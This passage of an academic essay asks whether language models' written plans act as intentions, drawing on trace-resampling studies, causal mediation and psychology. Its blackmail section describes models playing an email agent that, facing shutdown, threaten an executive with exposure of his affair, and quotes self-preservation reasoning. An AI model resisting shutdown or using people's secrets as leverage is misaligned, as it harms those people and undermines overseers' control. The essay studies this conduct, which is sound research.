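The researchers added a phase for running the software's existing tests, which Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did often without instructions. DeepSeek-V3 didn't, and it completed only 56–59% of the phases in the longer plan. Asking for a summary of the changes at the end made little difference to these three models. DeepSeek-R1's results, however, show that a new plan can disrupt an agent without guiding it. The model wrote malformed commands in 413 runs with the summary phase added and in 349 runs with the reproduction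 phase removed.

Removing the standard plan lowered the number of bugs fixed by every model, including the DeepSeek models, which followed it poorly. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. Periodic reminders helped all four models fix more bugs, but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. An instructed plan can therefore affect how well an agent works even when the agent's actions don't match it. On the second, harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average, but this comparison used only 31 problems.

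All of these experiments changed an instruction, and an agent can disobey an instruction without abandoning its own plan. If the visitor's husband sends her an itinerary for Monday and she flies on Sunday anyway, she has followed her own plan instead of his. Devstral-small may likewise have planned to reproduce the bug first and then followed that plan. Liu and colleagues suspect that models learn such workflows in training and prefer them to an unfamiliar order.

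Compliance is ambiguous too. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an agent may follow a new plan out of obedience, and whether such obedience can amount to intention is a separate question. An instructed plan is also the same for every bug, and the agent receives it before seeing any code. When the agent writes its own plan, it has already read the problem, and its earlier reasoning may give it grounds to return to that plan if someone changes it. To test such a plan, researchers would have to wait for the agent to write it, replace it with another that suits the same bug, and let the run continue.

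## Removing a statement and letting the model continue

Replacing "I will book the Sunday evening flight" with a Monday plan written by the researchers can mislead them in two ways. The model has just noted that the visitor is free from six on Sunday, so it might never have written the Monday plan at that point, and its reaction to that plan is poor evidence of how it treats its own. The model may also restore the Sunday plan by writing "Sunday evening still looks best" a few lines later, and then book Sunday. The researchers then conclude that the plan had no effect, although a Sunday plan was in the trace when the model made the booking.

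Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with both problems by having the model write the replacement. They cut the trace just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times, which they call resampling. Because sampling is partly random, some continuations bring the old plan back in new words and others leave it out. The researchers keep the continuations in which the plan stays absent and compare their outcomes with the model's behavior when the plan is present.

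They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the text before it, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences are usually off-policy. A sentence the same model wrote in another trace also counts as off-policy, because it may not fit the new context.

### Measuring the effect of a removal

Macar and colleagues compare the two sets of endings with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a* without the sentence and Q(*a*) is its probability with the sentence, then

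D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*a*) × ln(P(*a*) / Q(*a*))

where the sum covers every possible outcome. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the two invented booking models, with P as the bookings after a Monday plan and Q as those after a Sunday plan, it is 1.36 for Model 1 and 0.012 for Model 2. For Model 3, it is infinite, because the model asks the visitor what she prefers only after a Monday plan. Model 3's control was 0, so the divergence, like other measures of change alone, can be high without any match to the plan.

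The simpler of the paper's two measures looks only at the sentence that replaces the original sentence *S*:

importance(*S*) = D(outcomes when the new sentence differs from *S* ‖ outcomes when *S* is present)

To decide whether two sentences differ, a program turns each into a list of numbers and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction. The new sentence counts as different if this similarity is below the median. This method is crude for plans because it might treat "I will book the Sunday evening flight" and "I will book the Monday morning flight" as the same, since they share most of their words.

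The second measure also requires the content of *S* to stay away for the rest of the trace:

importance++(*S*) = D(outcomes when nothing similar to *S* appears from that point on ‖ outcomes when *S* is present)

Resilience is the number of times researchers must remove a statement before the model stops writing it again. They resample from the statement's position and find the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, they add one to the count and resample from that sentence's position. They stop when no new sentence is similar enough or when they reach a preset maximum.

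A plan can keep coming back after it is removed without having the stability that Bratman attributes to intentions. Bratman's visitor keeps a plan she has already made, while the booking model has lost its plan and has to produce it again. It may do so simply because the request still points to Sunday. High resilience shows that the remaining text tends to generate the plan, but a common cause would produce the same result. Researchers could test stability by leaving the plan in place and adding a modest reason to reconsider it, such as a slightly cheaper flight on Monday.

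### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from work by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex's session begins at 4:53 p.m., and the emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.

The researchers used four open models (two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1). For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the endings into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role in the reasoning, such as self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") or plan generation (a sentence proposing to threaten Kyle by email).

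Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003, a divergence that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points if a model blackmailed Kyle half the time. Plan-generation sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect. The simpler measure had shown little difference between the categories, perhaps because the models often wrote the removed content again.

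We should treat the exact values with some caution. If researchers drew two batches of 100 continuations from the same text, and half of all continuations ended in blackmail, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01, several times the figure for self-preservation. With samples of that size, we couldn't distinguish the reported effect from no effect.

Chance can also make resilient statements look more important than they are. If a plan reappears so often that only 10 continuations stay free of it, and the researchers compare those with 100 that contain it, the average divergence due to chance rises to about 0.055. Comparing samples of equal size would show whether this effect explains any of the gap between plans and self-preservation statements.

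### Stated motives and stated plans

A self-preservation statement expresses a motive, while a plan specifies an action. Alex could try to survive by threatening Kyle or by sending him a business case for keeping the system, which the judge would classify as a professional appeal. "My survival takes precedence" doesn't settle which of these to do, whereas "I will threaten to expose the affair" does. Bratman similarly distinguishes desires, which an agent weighs, from intentions, which settle what to do. On his account, we would expect removing the plan to have a larger effect than removing the self-preservation statement.

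A sentence about survival may be the most alarming one to someone reading a log, but the blackmail may not depend on it. A duller sentence about whom to email may have more influence on what the model does.

The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* concludes that self-preservation statements "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". This is a reasonable claim about the sentences, but it is little evidence about whether the threat of being wiped drives the blackmail, because that threat remains in the emails after the sentence is removed. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A written motive could therefore be only a report, like the visitor's letter to her sister. Macar and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence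 about whether self-preservation is occurring. A better test of the motive would remove the planned wipe from the emails and leave the affair in.

A motive might also act through many sentences at once, as an unmentioned hint did in another of the paper's experiments. Removing one kind of sentence would then miss much of the motive's influence.

The labels don't separate motives from plans perfectly, either. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasises survival, so "I must threaten Kyle or I will be wiped" would probably go into that group, although it states a plan. Such sentences can't easily explain why the group scored so low, because if plans matter, including them should have raised its score. But the comparison would be clearer if the labels separated a motive from a plan when both occur in one sentence.

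The experiment removes a plan without substituting a particular alternative, so even for plans it is not quite a test of counterfactual control. To test for control, the researchers would need to wait until the model itself wrote a plan for a professional appeal, put that plan in the trace and see whether the model carried it out.

### Inserting doubt

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail: expressions of doubt, ethical concerns, consequences, questions, suggestions to pause and mentions of alternatives. They also used a whistleblowing scenario, in which a model might likewise expose private information. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended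 meaning.

Off-policy insertions hardly changed the outcomes. On-policy insertions had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random points instead of at the five most influential positions in each trace. Inserting self-preservation statements, whether on-policy or off-policy, had almost no effect on blackmail, which agrees with the results of removing them.

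The researchers also classified what happened in the 128 characters before and after each insertion. The table includes a similar experiment on maths problems. The remaining cases fall into a third category, in which the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
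|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the nearby plan almost as often as on-policy ones but had little effect on how the run ended. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The model is thinking about the passcode Kyle needs for the wipe when the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considers telling others about the affair so that they will remove him. This counts as a plan shift, but it brings the model closer to using Kyle's secret against him. The model may also return to its old plan later. Some shifts might have happened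 without any insertion, since a model working through a list of emails often changes direction.

In a later presentation, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence because it is "not me" or "not relevant". The second reason seems more plausible. Sentences the same model wrote in another context did no better than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style was apparently not enough.

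*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against "not me". The researchers edited the traces of four open models on exam questions and asked the models whether anyone had changed them. The models did only modestly better than guessing when warned that edits were possible, and no better than guessing without the warning. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's trace as to their own. But when told that a step had been added and asked to find it, the models correctly located an irrelevant added step in 42.5–89.5% of cases on one set of questions. These results don't rule out the first explanation, because a model might still give less weight to a sentence without being able to report that anything is wrong with it.

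The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they made more specific points. In one example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows speculation that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. It is an objection to that particular idea, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. Who wrote a sentence doesn't affect the model's probabilities, so the advantage has to come from the words and how they fit the context. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so choosing words to which the model assigns high probability isn't enough.

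### Why inserted sentences worked on the grid

The weak effect of off-policy sentences is surprising because in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a handwritten sentence, which is also off-policy, usually switched the model's choice of move. An edit can therefore be off-policy and still change what the model does.

One possible explanation is that the grid experiment forced the model to choose immediately, whereas Alex could keep reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that in ordinary grid runs, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The move it prefers just after an insertion might therefore not be its final choice. The blackmail results fit this explanation, since the inserted sentences often changed the nearby text but rarely the outcome. Neither study tested the explanation directly. To do so, researchers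 could insert the same sentence into both kinds of task, force a choice in half of the runs and let the model continue in the other half.

The decisions also differ. On the grid, the model picks one of four moves and compares them largely in its written reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, the model is influenced by pages of emails that point towards a threat and by any reluctance it acquired in training. These influences remain after the insertion and could outweigh a single sentence. Nobody has separated this explanation from the others either, but the maths results suggest that the task matters, because handwritten sentences there were the most likely to have a local effect and resampled ones the least likely.

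The content of the sentences may matter more. The grid sentence named the model's second-favourite move, so it pushed the model towards something it was already considering. Most sentences in the blackmail experiment named no action, and a model can accept "I'm not sure" and still choose blackmail. The grid experiment supports this explanation, because a sentence that named no move seldom changed the choice.

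Robotics also provides some support. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) changed which object a robot's reasoning named. This lowered the robot's success rate by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was correct. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying reasoning that named the right one recovered 47.8 points of the lost success. The recovery is better evidence of control because the robot had to do what the new reasoning described, whereas confusion alone could have caused the failures in the other case. But the robot's task was much simpler than Alex's, so this result doesn't separate content from simplicity. To separate them, researchers could give Alex a handwritten plan to send Kyle a business case and measure how often Alex sends one.

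### Selecting continuations

One objection to Macar and colleagues' method is that continuations may lack the old plan because the model was already moving toward a different choice. Suppose the booking model continues 100 times from the point just before its Sunday plan. In some runs, it writes that the visitor will be tired after seeing her friend, never returns to the Sunday plan, and books Monday. If researchers keep only the runs without a Sunday plan, they will find many Monday bookings and may conclude that the plan's absence caused them, when the remark about tiredness led the model both to drop the plan and to book Monday.

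He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that once we fix all the text before a step, the random draw that selects the next step has no hidden connection with the difficulty of the task. Comparing different next steps is therefore like comparing groups in a randomised experiment. The comparison loses this protection if researchers also select runs by what happens later, which introduces an error that He and colleagues call post-treatment bias. They make this point about judges that see a whole trace, but it also applies to importance++, which keeps only runs in which the statement never returns.

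The simpler importance measure avoids this error because it selects runs by the new sentence alone, but it can't handle plans that reappear later. On-policy insertions also largely avoid the error, provided the researchers choose a sentence before seeing what follows and then draw fresh continuations. All these continuations start from the same text, and the model has no separate memory that could already hold a decision to take a different course. The chosen sentence may still introduce a new fact or idea along with doubt. A model is also more likely to produce sentences that express doubt at points where it was already wavering. If researchers use only those points for the on-policy edits, they should use the same points for the off-policy ones.

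The selection bias is a bigger problem for the finding about plans than for the one about motives. A trace that never mentions anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whether or not such plans cause threats. Selecting these traces could therefore be enough to make plans look important. It could also hide an effect of self-preservation statements, but only if it cancelled that effect almost exactly in all four models. Inserting such statements also had little effect, and that experiment doesn't depend on the same selection.

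The 20 starting traces for each model involve a different kind of selection, since all of them ended in blackmail. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses the similar practice of studying only traces that led to correct answers. A model can reach a correct answer by using its trace or by taking a shortcut. Correct answers that didn't come from a shortcut must mostly have relied on the trace, so among correct answers, trace use and shortcuts can appear related even if they are unrelated overall. The blackmail results likewise describe only traces that ended in a threat. A statement about survival might have more influence in traces that usually end with Alex accepting the shutdown, which would need a separate test.

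Resampling also helps little when the model almost always writes the same plan. When a coding agent's next action barely varies between replays, the method used by He and colleagues substitutes another action and runs it in the real environment. This brings back the risk that the agent would never have chosen that action.

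## Partial dependence and what it implies

Changing a written plan usually changes a model's actions in only some cases. In Somov and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B gave the answer implied by an edited program trace 47% of the time. A figure like this may mean that the text competes with other influences, that it matters in some cases and not in others, or that researchers have run too few trials to tell.

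### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the visitor sends a second version of her request that mentions a breakfast meeting near her hotel on Monday. The model is now more likely to write a Monday plan and to book a Monday flight. The new request might change the booking by changing the plan, and it might also change the booking directly.

Researchers can separate these routes by combining each request with each plan. The table gives invented figures for how often the model books Monday.

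| | Sunday plan | Monday plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 10% | 40% |
| Request with Monday breakfast | 60% | 90% |

Suppose the model always writes a Sunday plan after the original request and a Monday plan after the new one. The total effect of the new request is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If researchers change the request and keep the Sunday plan, Monday bookings rise by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is the direct effect. If they keep the original request and swap in the Monday plan, Monday bookings rise by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is the indirect effect.

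These are the natural direct and indirect effects that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines for causal models in general. (The paper first appeared in 2001, and according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the direct effect in 1992 under another name.) "Natural" means that the plan takes the value it would have had under one of the two requests, and not a value the researcher prefers. If *z* stands for a possible plan, the general formulas are

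direct effect = Σ [P(action | new, *z*) − P(action | old, *z*)] × P(*z* | old)

indirect effect = Σ P(action | old, *z*) × [P(*z* | new) − P(*z* | old)]

where "new" and "old" are the requests and each sum covers every plan the model might write.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may itself affect recovery. To find the drug's direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug while keeping his aspirin at the level he would have chosen without it, so they would need to observe the same patient twice. With a language model, researchers can start again from the same text as often as they like. The formulas also require that nothing hidden influences both the plan and the action. In the drug example, a patient's general health could influence both his aspirin use and his recovery,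 but nothing comparable affects a model once the request is fixed.

When there are only two possible plans, the indirect effect is the plan's control over the action under the original request, multiplied by the change in how often the model writes that plan. In the example, the new request raises the frequency of Monday plans from 0 to 1, so the indirect effect equals control, which is 0.30. If the request raised the frequency only from 0.1 to 0.8, the indirect effect would fall to 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21, with control unchanged. If the model wrote the same plan after both requests, the indirect effect would be zero even if the plan completely controlled the action, so a small indirect effect is weak evidence against control.

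The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the Monday plan raises Monday bookings by 30 percentage points after either request. They don't always add up. Suppose the model books Monday 90% of the time when the request and the plan both favour Monday, and 10% of the time otherwise. The total effect is still 0.80, but switching only the request or only the plan to Monday changes nothing, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. If either one is enough to produce 90%, both effects are 0.80 and their sum is twice the total. Saying "the plan carries 37.5% of the effect" (0.30 ÷ 0.80) can therefore mislead, so researchers should report the probability of a Monday booking for all four combinations of request and plan.

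### Moving a hinted trace

Macar and colleagues measured something close to an indirect effect, using hints instead of flight requests. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each exam question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each one, they hand-picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

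They then cut each trace after every sentence, pasted the text up to each cut after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from there. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The share usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was also 30% less common in traces where the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider, and each choice makes the wrong answer a little more likely.

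This is good evidence that a trace can carry the influence of something it never mentions, but weaker evidence of how much of the hint's influence passes through the trace. All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer. A random sample of traces written with the hint would include some that ended in other answers, and moving those would have had less effect. The gradual rise is also not very surprising, because almost any trace that ends in answer B should make B more likely as it nears its conclusion. Moving traces that reached the same wrong answer without the hint would show whether hinted traces have a different effect.

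*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measures a hint's direct effect on the answer by adding the hint to the question while keeping the trace the model wrote without it. It measures the indirect effect, through the trace, by removing the hint while keeping the trace the model wrote with it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was still larger for a Gemma model on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for a Llama model on two. The direct effect generally dominated when the hint gave the answer in a block of metadata, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested option. The same model can therefore depend on its trace more for some influences than for others.

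In one case, the two routes had opposite effects. With the metadata hint, the traces of the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect, meaning that moving them to the unhinted question made the hinted answer less likely.

The study was meant to cover traces that didn't mention the hint. But the language model that checked for mentions caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the traces in the study probably did mention the hint.

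Both experiments move the whole trace, so they can't separate a stated plan from the facts and comparisons around it. In another study, Macar and colleagues looked at particular kinds of sentence in Qwen3-8B's traces as it decided whether to interview job candidates. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a Black woman or a White man, for example. On average over eight versions of the task, the sentences in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the difference between these two groups, and the result was statistically significant in five versions. However, this figure comes from a regression and not from editing the traces, so some sentences may have accompanied the decision without affecting it.

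Macar and colleagues give an example of such a sentence. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time, but writing it barely changes the chance of a rejection, which the earlier text has already made very likely. The sentence might still control the decision. Their measure compares the rejection rate just before and just after the sentence, so it can't show what would happen if someone changed "no" to "yes".

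### What an average of 0.30 can mean

Suppose researchers test the booking model on ten requests and report average control of 0.30. Control might be 0.30 for every request. Or the plan might have complete control for three requests and none for the other seven, perhaps because those seven give a flight number, in which case the average doesn't describe any of the requests.

A single run of each request under each plan can't distinguish these possibilities. If the model never books Monday after a Sunday plan, about three in ten bookings will change in either case. Repeated runs can reveal the difference. In 20 runs of each request after a Monday plan, an all-or-nothing model will book Monday every time for three requests and never for the rest, while a model with uniform control will book Monday about six times for each request. Researchers should look for such differences because the inserted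 sentence in the grid experiment worked less often when the model was already confident.

A partial score can also mean that the plan controls how the model does something but not whether it does it. Suppose the plan specifies a day, an airline and a seat, but editing these details changes only the seat the model books. If researchers average control over the three details, they will report about 0.33, although the plan has complete control over the seat and none over the day or airline. In the blackmail scenario, investigators would learn little about why the model threatened Kyle from a plan that controlled only the wording of its email to him.

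Finally, a partial score might be a chance result. If *n* is the number of runs under each plan, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true probabilities of the action, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 100 runs under each plan and both probabilities near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07. By the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors, researchers can't distinguish a difference below about 0.14 from zero. Even a true difference of 0.14 would pass that standard only about half the time, and researchers would need about 200 runs under each plan to detect it reliably. To lower the limit to 0.05, they would need nearly 770 runs under each plan. The limit is lower when both probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If both are 5%, for example, it is about 0.06 with 100 runs under each plan.

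These limits apply to published designs. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations from each cut, enough to detect a large jump at one sentence but not to tell reliably which of several small increases were real. Their selection rule has a similar weakness. If a model gives an answer 20% of the time with or without a hint, chance alone will produce a gap of more than ten points about 3% of the time, so a search through many questions will select some on which the hint has no effect.

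*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into traces and draws 100 responses to each of 50 queries for each model and condition. For one query, the limit is again about 0.14. Pooling all 50 queries gives 5,000 responses per condition and lowers the limit to about 0.02 for the average over those queries. That average doesn't show whether the hint worked strongly on a few queries or weakly on all of them. Researchers need more runs of each query to find that out.

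Researchers can avoid sampling error when the action is a single token, such as the letter of an answer, by reading its probability directly from the model, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does. If the model writes more reasoning between the plan and the action, they usually have to estimate the probability by sampling.

### Fixing the randomness in one run

Suppose a log shows that Model 1 wrote a Sunday plan and booked Sunday. An investigator wants to know whether the model would have booked Monday in that run if it had written a Monday plan. Model 1 books Monday in 80% of runs after a Monday plan, but those runs use new random draws, so they don't show what would have happened with the draws in the logged run.

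Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, offer a way to answer such questions. They describe the choice of each token as a contest. Every possible token *w* has a score ℓ(*w*) computed by the model and a random number U(*w*) drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total wins:

next token = the *w* with the largest ℓ(*w*) + U(*w*)

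This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. It also puts all the randomness into the numbers U(*w*), so they determine the whole text. The method draws a set of numbers that could have produced the logged text, makes an intervention, and generates the text again with the same numbers.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on a model they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and regenerated each one with the edited model, using matching random numbers. Of the new sentences, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too, because an early difference in wording affects every later token. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. The researchers changed the model's weights, but the method would also work for a change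 to a written plan.

We can treat Model 1's booking as a single choice between two flights. It books Monday in 10% of runs after a Sunday plan and in 80% after a Monday plan. With the random numbers fixed, a run that books Monday after a Sunday plan will also book Monday after a Monday plan, because the Monday plan only raises Monday's score relative to Sunday's. So 10% of runs book Monday with either plan, 20% book Sunday with either plan, and 70% follow the plan. The logged run booked Sunday, so it belongs to one of the last two groups, and the chance that a Monday plan would have changed the booking is 70 ÷ 90, or about 78%.

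The answer depends on an assumption about the randomness. The same rates of 10% and 80% could also arise if the 10 in 100 runs that book Monday after a Sunday plan would all book Sunday after a Monday plan. Then 80 of the 90 runs that book Sunday after a Sunday plan would book Monday after a Monday plan, and the chance would be 89%.

The range can be much wider when control is weak. Suppose a model books Monday in half of all runs whichever plan it writes, so control is zero. With fixed Gumbel noise, changing the plan never changes the booking. But under a different mechanism with the same percentages, changing the plan could reverse the booking in every run. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on new runs can't in general identify the right mechanism, and they defend their choice of Gumbel noise partly by its long use in research on human decisions.

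A developer that had saved the random numbers from a run, and knew how its software used them, could repeat the run exactly without assuming anything, which would help in investigating an incident. But it would be strange if a plan counted as an intention under one sampling routine but not another, so the probabilities over many runs seem a better basis for deciding whether it is one.

### How far people's intentions control their behaviour

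People's intentions also only partly control what they do. In correlational studies, intentions predict behaviour fairly well, and McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53. But as *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out, this correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if someone changed the intentions. Agreement between a model's plan and its actions has the same limitation.

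Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and later measured what people did. Relative to the comparison group, the treatments raised average intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d* = 0.66) and changed average behaviour by 0.36. If scores are normally distributed, a behaviour difference of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen treated person will do more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen untreated person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that intentions do influence behaviour, but less than the correlational studies suggested.

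Later reviews of narrower subjects differ on the size of the effect. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, found a weaker effect on exercise. McDermott, who also included healthy eating, found an effect closer to Webb and Sheeran's. The figures in the table come from a review by Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*.

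| | Experiments | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Even these figures may overstate how much intentions control behaviour. A treatment that strengthens someone's intention to exercise may also make her more confident or teach her how to do it. Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention explained only part of the change in behaviour. Conner and Norman report that 15 other experiments barely changed intentions (0.07) but changed behaviour by 0.20. Some of the 0.36 therefore probably did not come from the change in intention, though subtracting 0.20 from it would be too simple because the two groups of experiments differed in other ways.

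Webb and Sheeran found that intentions mattered less for behaviours likely to become habits and more when people had greater control over the behaviour. Intentions can also have a partial effect on average because some people don't act on them at all. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* reports a 48% gap for exercise and attributes it to people who intended to exercise but didn't.

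If people can intend to exercise and often fail to, partial control alone doesn't disqualify a model's plan as an intention. But we should expect the plan to have more control than the intentions in the human studies. Some of those studies measured behaviour months after the treatment, which gave people plenty of time to forget or change their minds, whereas a model's plan is usually still in its input when it acts, perhaps a few seconds later. The psychologists also assumed that their questionnaires measured intentions, so their results don't show that every statement with weak control is an intention.

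### Thresholds, degrees and aspects

The simplest way to judge a partial score is to set a threshold, such as counting a plan as an intention if its control is at least 0.5. A threshold may help someone decide which logs to investigate, but it works badly as an account of intention. A model whose plan has complete control for some requests and none for others would pass or fail depending on which requests the researchers included. Two teams that each ran 100 trials under each plan could also easily disagree about a model near the threshold.

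A threshold gives odd results for long plans too. Suppose a model carries out each of seven planned steps with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and never takes these steps without the plan. Each step has control of 0.9, but the model completes all seven only 48% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would count as intending each step but not the whole plan. This fits poorly with Bratman's account, on which an agent's intentions should fit together into a larger plan.

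Another possibility is to treat partial control as partial intention. Psychologists measure how strong and how stable an intention is, and both affect what people do. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with more stable intentions and 0.27 for those with less stable ones. But this difference doesn't imply that a less stable intention is only partly an intention.

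Control also depends on competing influences, so a firm instruction in the prompt can lower a plan's control even when the plan is unchanged. A plan with control of 0.30 for every request does little to settle what the model will do, and in that respect it is more like a desire, in Bratman's sense, than a weak intention.

It is most useful to treat a plan as an intention only about what it controls. If editing the plan changes the seat but not the day, the plan can count as an intention about the seat only. This fits Bratman's view that plans are partial. The same approach suits a plan that controls what the model does for some kinds of request but not others, because researchers can say which kinds instead of averaging over all of them.

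Researchers should count only control over what the plan specifies. Otherwise, almost every plan would be an intention about something, because almost any sentence controls something, if only the wording of the next one. If a plan to book Sunday affects only the politeness of the confirmation email, it isn't an intention to be polite, because it doesn't mention politeness.

This approach doesn't help when a plan has the same weak influence on the same detail in every case. If a Monday plan raises the chance of a Monday booking from 10% to 40%, whatever the request, then no part of the plan fully controls the day of travel, even within a narrower set of requests. Researchers can report both percentages and say that the plan influences the day, but saying that the plan settles it would be misleading.

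## Control without intention, and intention without control

Even a plan with complete control over an action may not be an intention. Suppose the visitor's husband gives her a shopping list, and she buys whatever is on it. If he changes "butter" to "margarine", she buys margarine. The list completely controls what she buys, but it isn't her intention. A configuration file is a clearer case, because the program that reads it presumably intends nothing. If someone changes one line of the booking software's settings from "economy" to "business", every ticket changes.

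There are hard cases in the other direction too, where an agent seems to have an intention although changing its written plan changes nothing.

### Lists, orders and forecasts

In an example from Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's notes don't match the man's basket, the notes are wrong, but if the list doesn't match the basket, the man has made a mistake. So the list is like an intention in that it sets a standard for what the man does and doesn't merely describe it. But the list guides him only because he intends to follow it, and he can also ignore it, notice that the butter has gone off, or buy the next best thing when the shop has run out.

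One reply is that a model, unlike the visitor, writes its own list. But a man who leaves a shopping list he wrote on the kitchen table hasn't left his intention there. A text controls behaviour only if something in the reader responds to it. The shopper has an intention to follow the list, while the booking software has a fixed rule.

A language model that follows an inserted plan might simply be obeying it. Researchers can check this by putting "I will book the Monday morning flight" in the trace in some runs, "Book the Monday morning flight" in the trace in others, and that same instruction in the visitor's message in the rest. The wording has to change because "I will book the Monday morning flight" in her message would mean that she was going to book it herself. If all three produce Monday bookings equally often, the model may be treating its own plan as one more instruction. If only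 the first-person plan produces them, simple obedience is a poor explanation.

Models often follow clear orders nearly every time, though, so researchers would learn little from equal rates near 100%. In that case, they could have the visitor also tell the model to disregard any instruction about the day and choose for itself. This cancels an order but gives the model no reason to drop a plan it adopted on its merits.

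Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related worry about desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* An AI agent's objectives come from the user's prompt, so any desires we attribute to it are "parasitic on explicit instructions". I don't think this is a strong reason to deny that the agent has intentions, since a soldier who marches because of an order still intends to march. But his intention is different from the order that caused it, and an inserted sentence might also cause an intention without being one.

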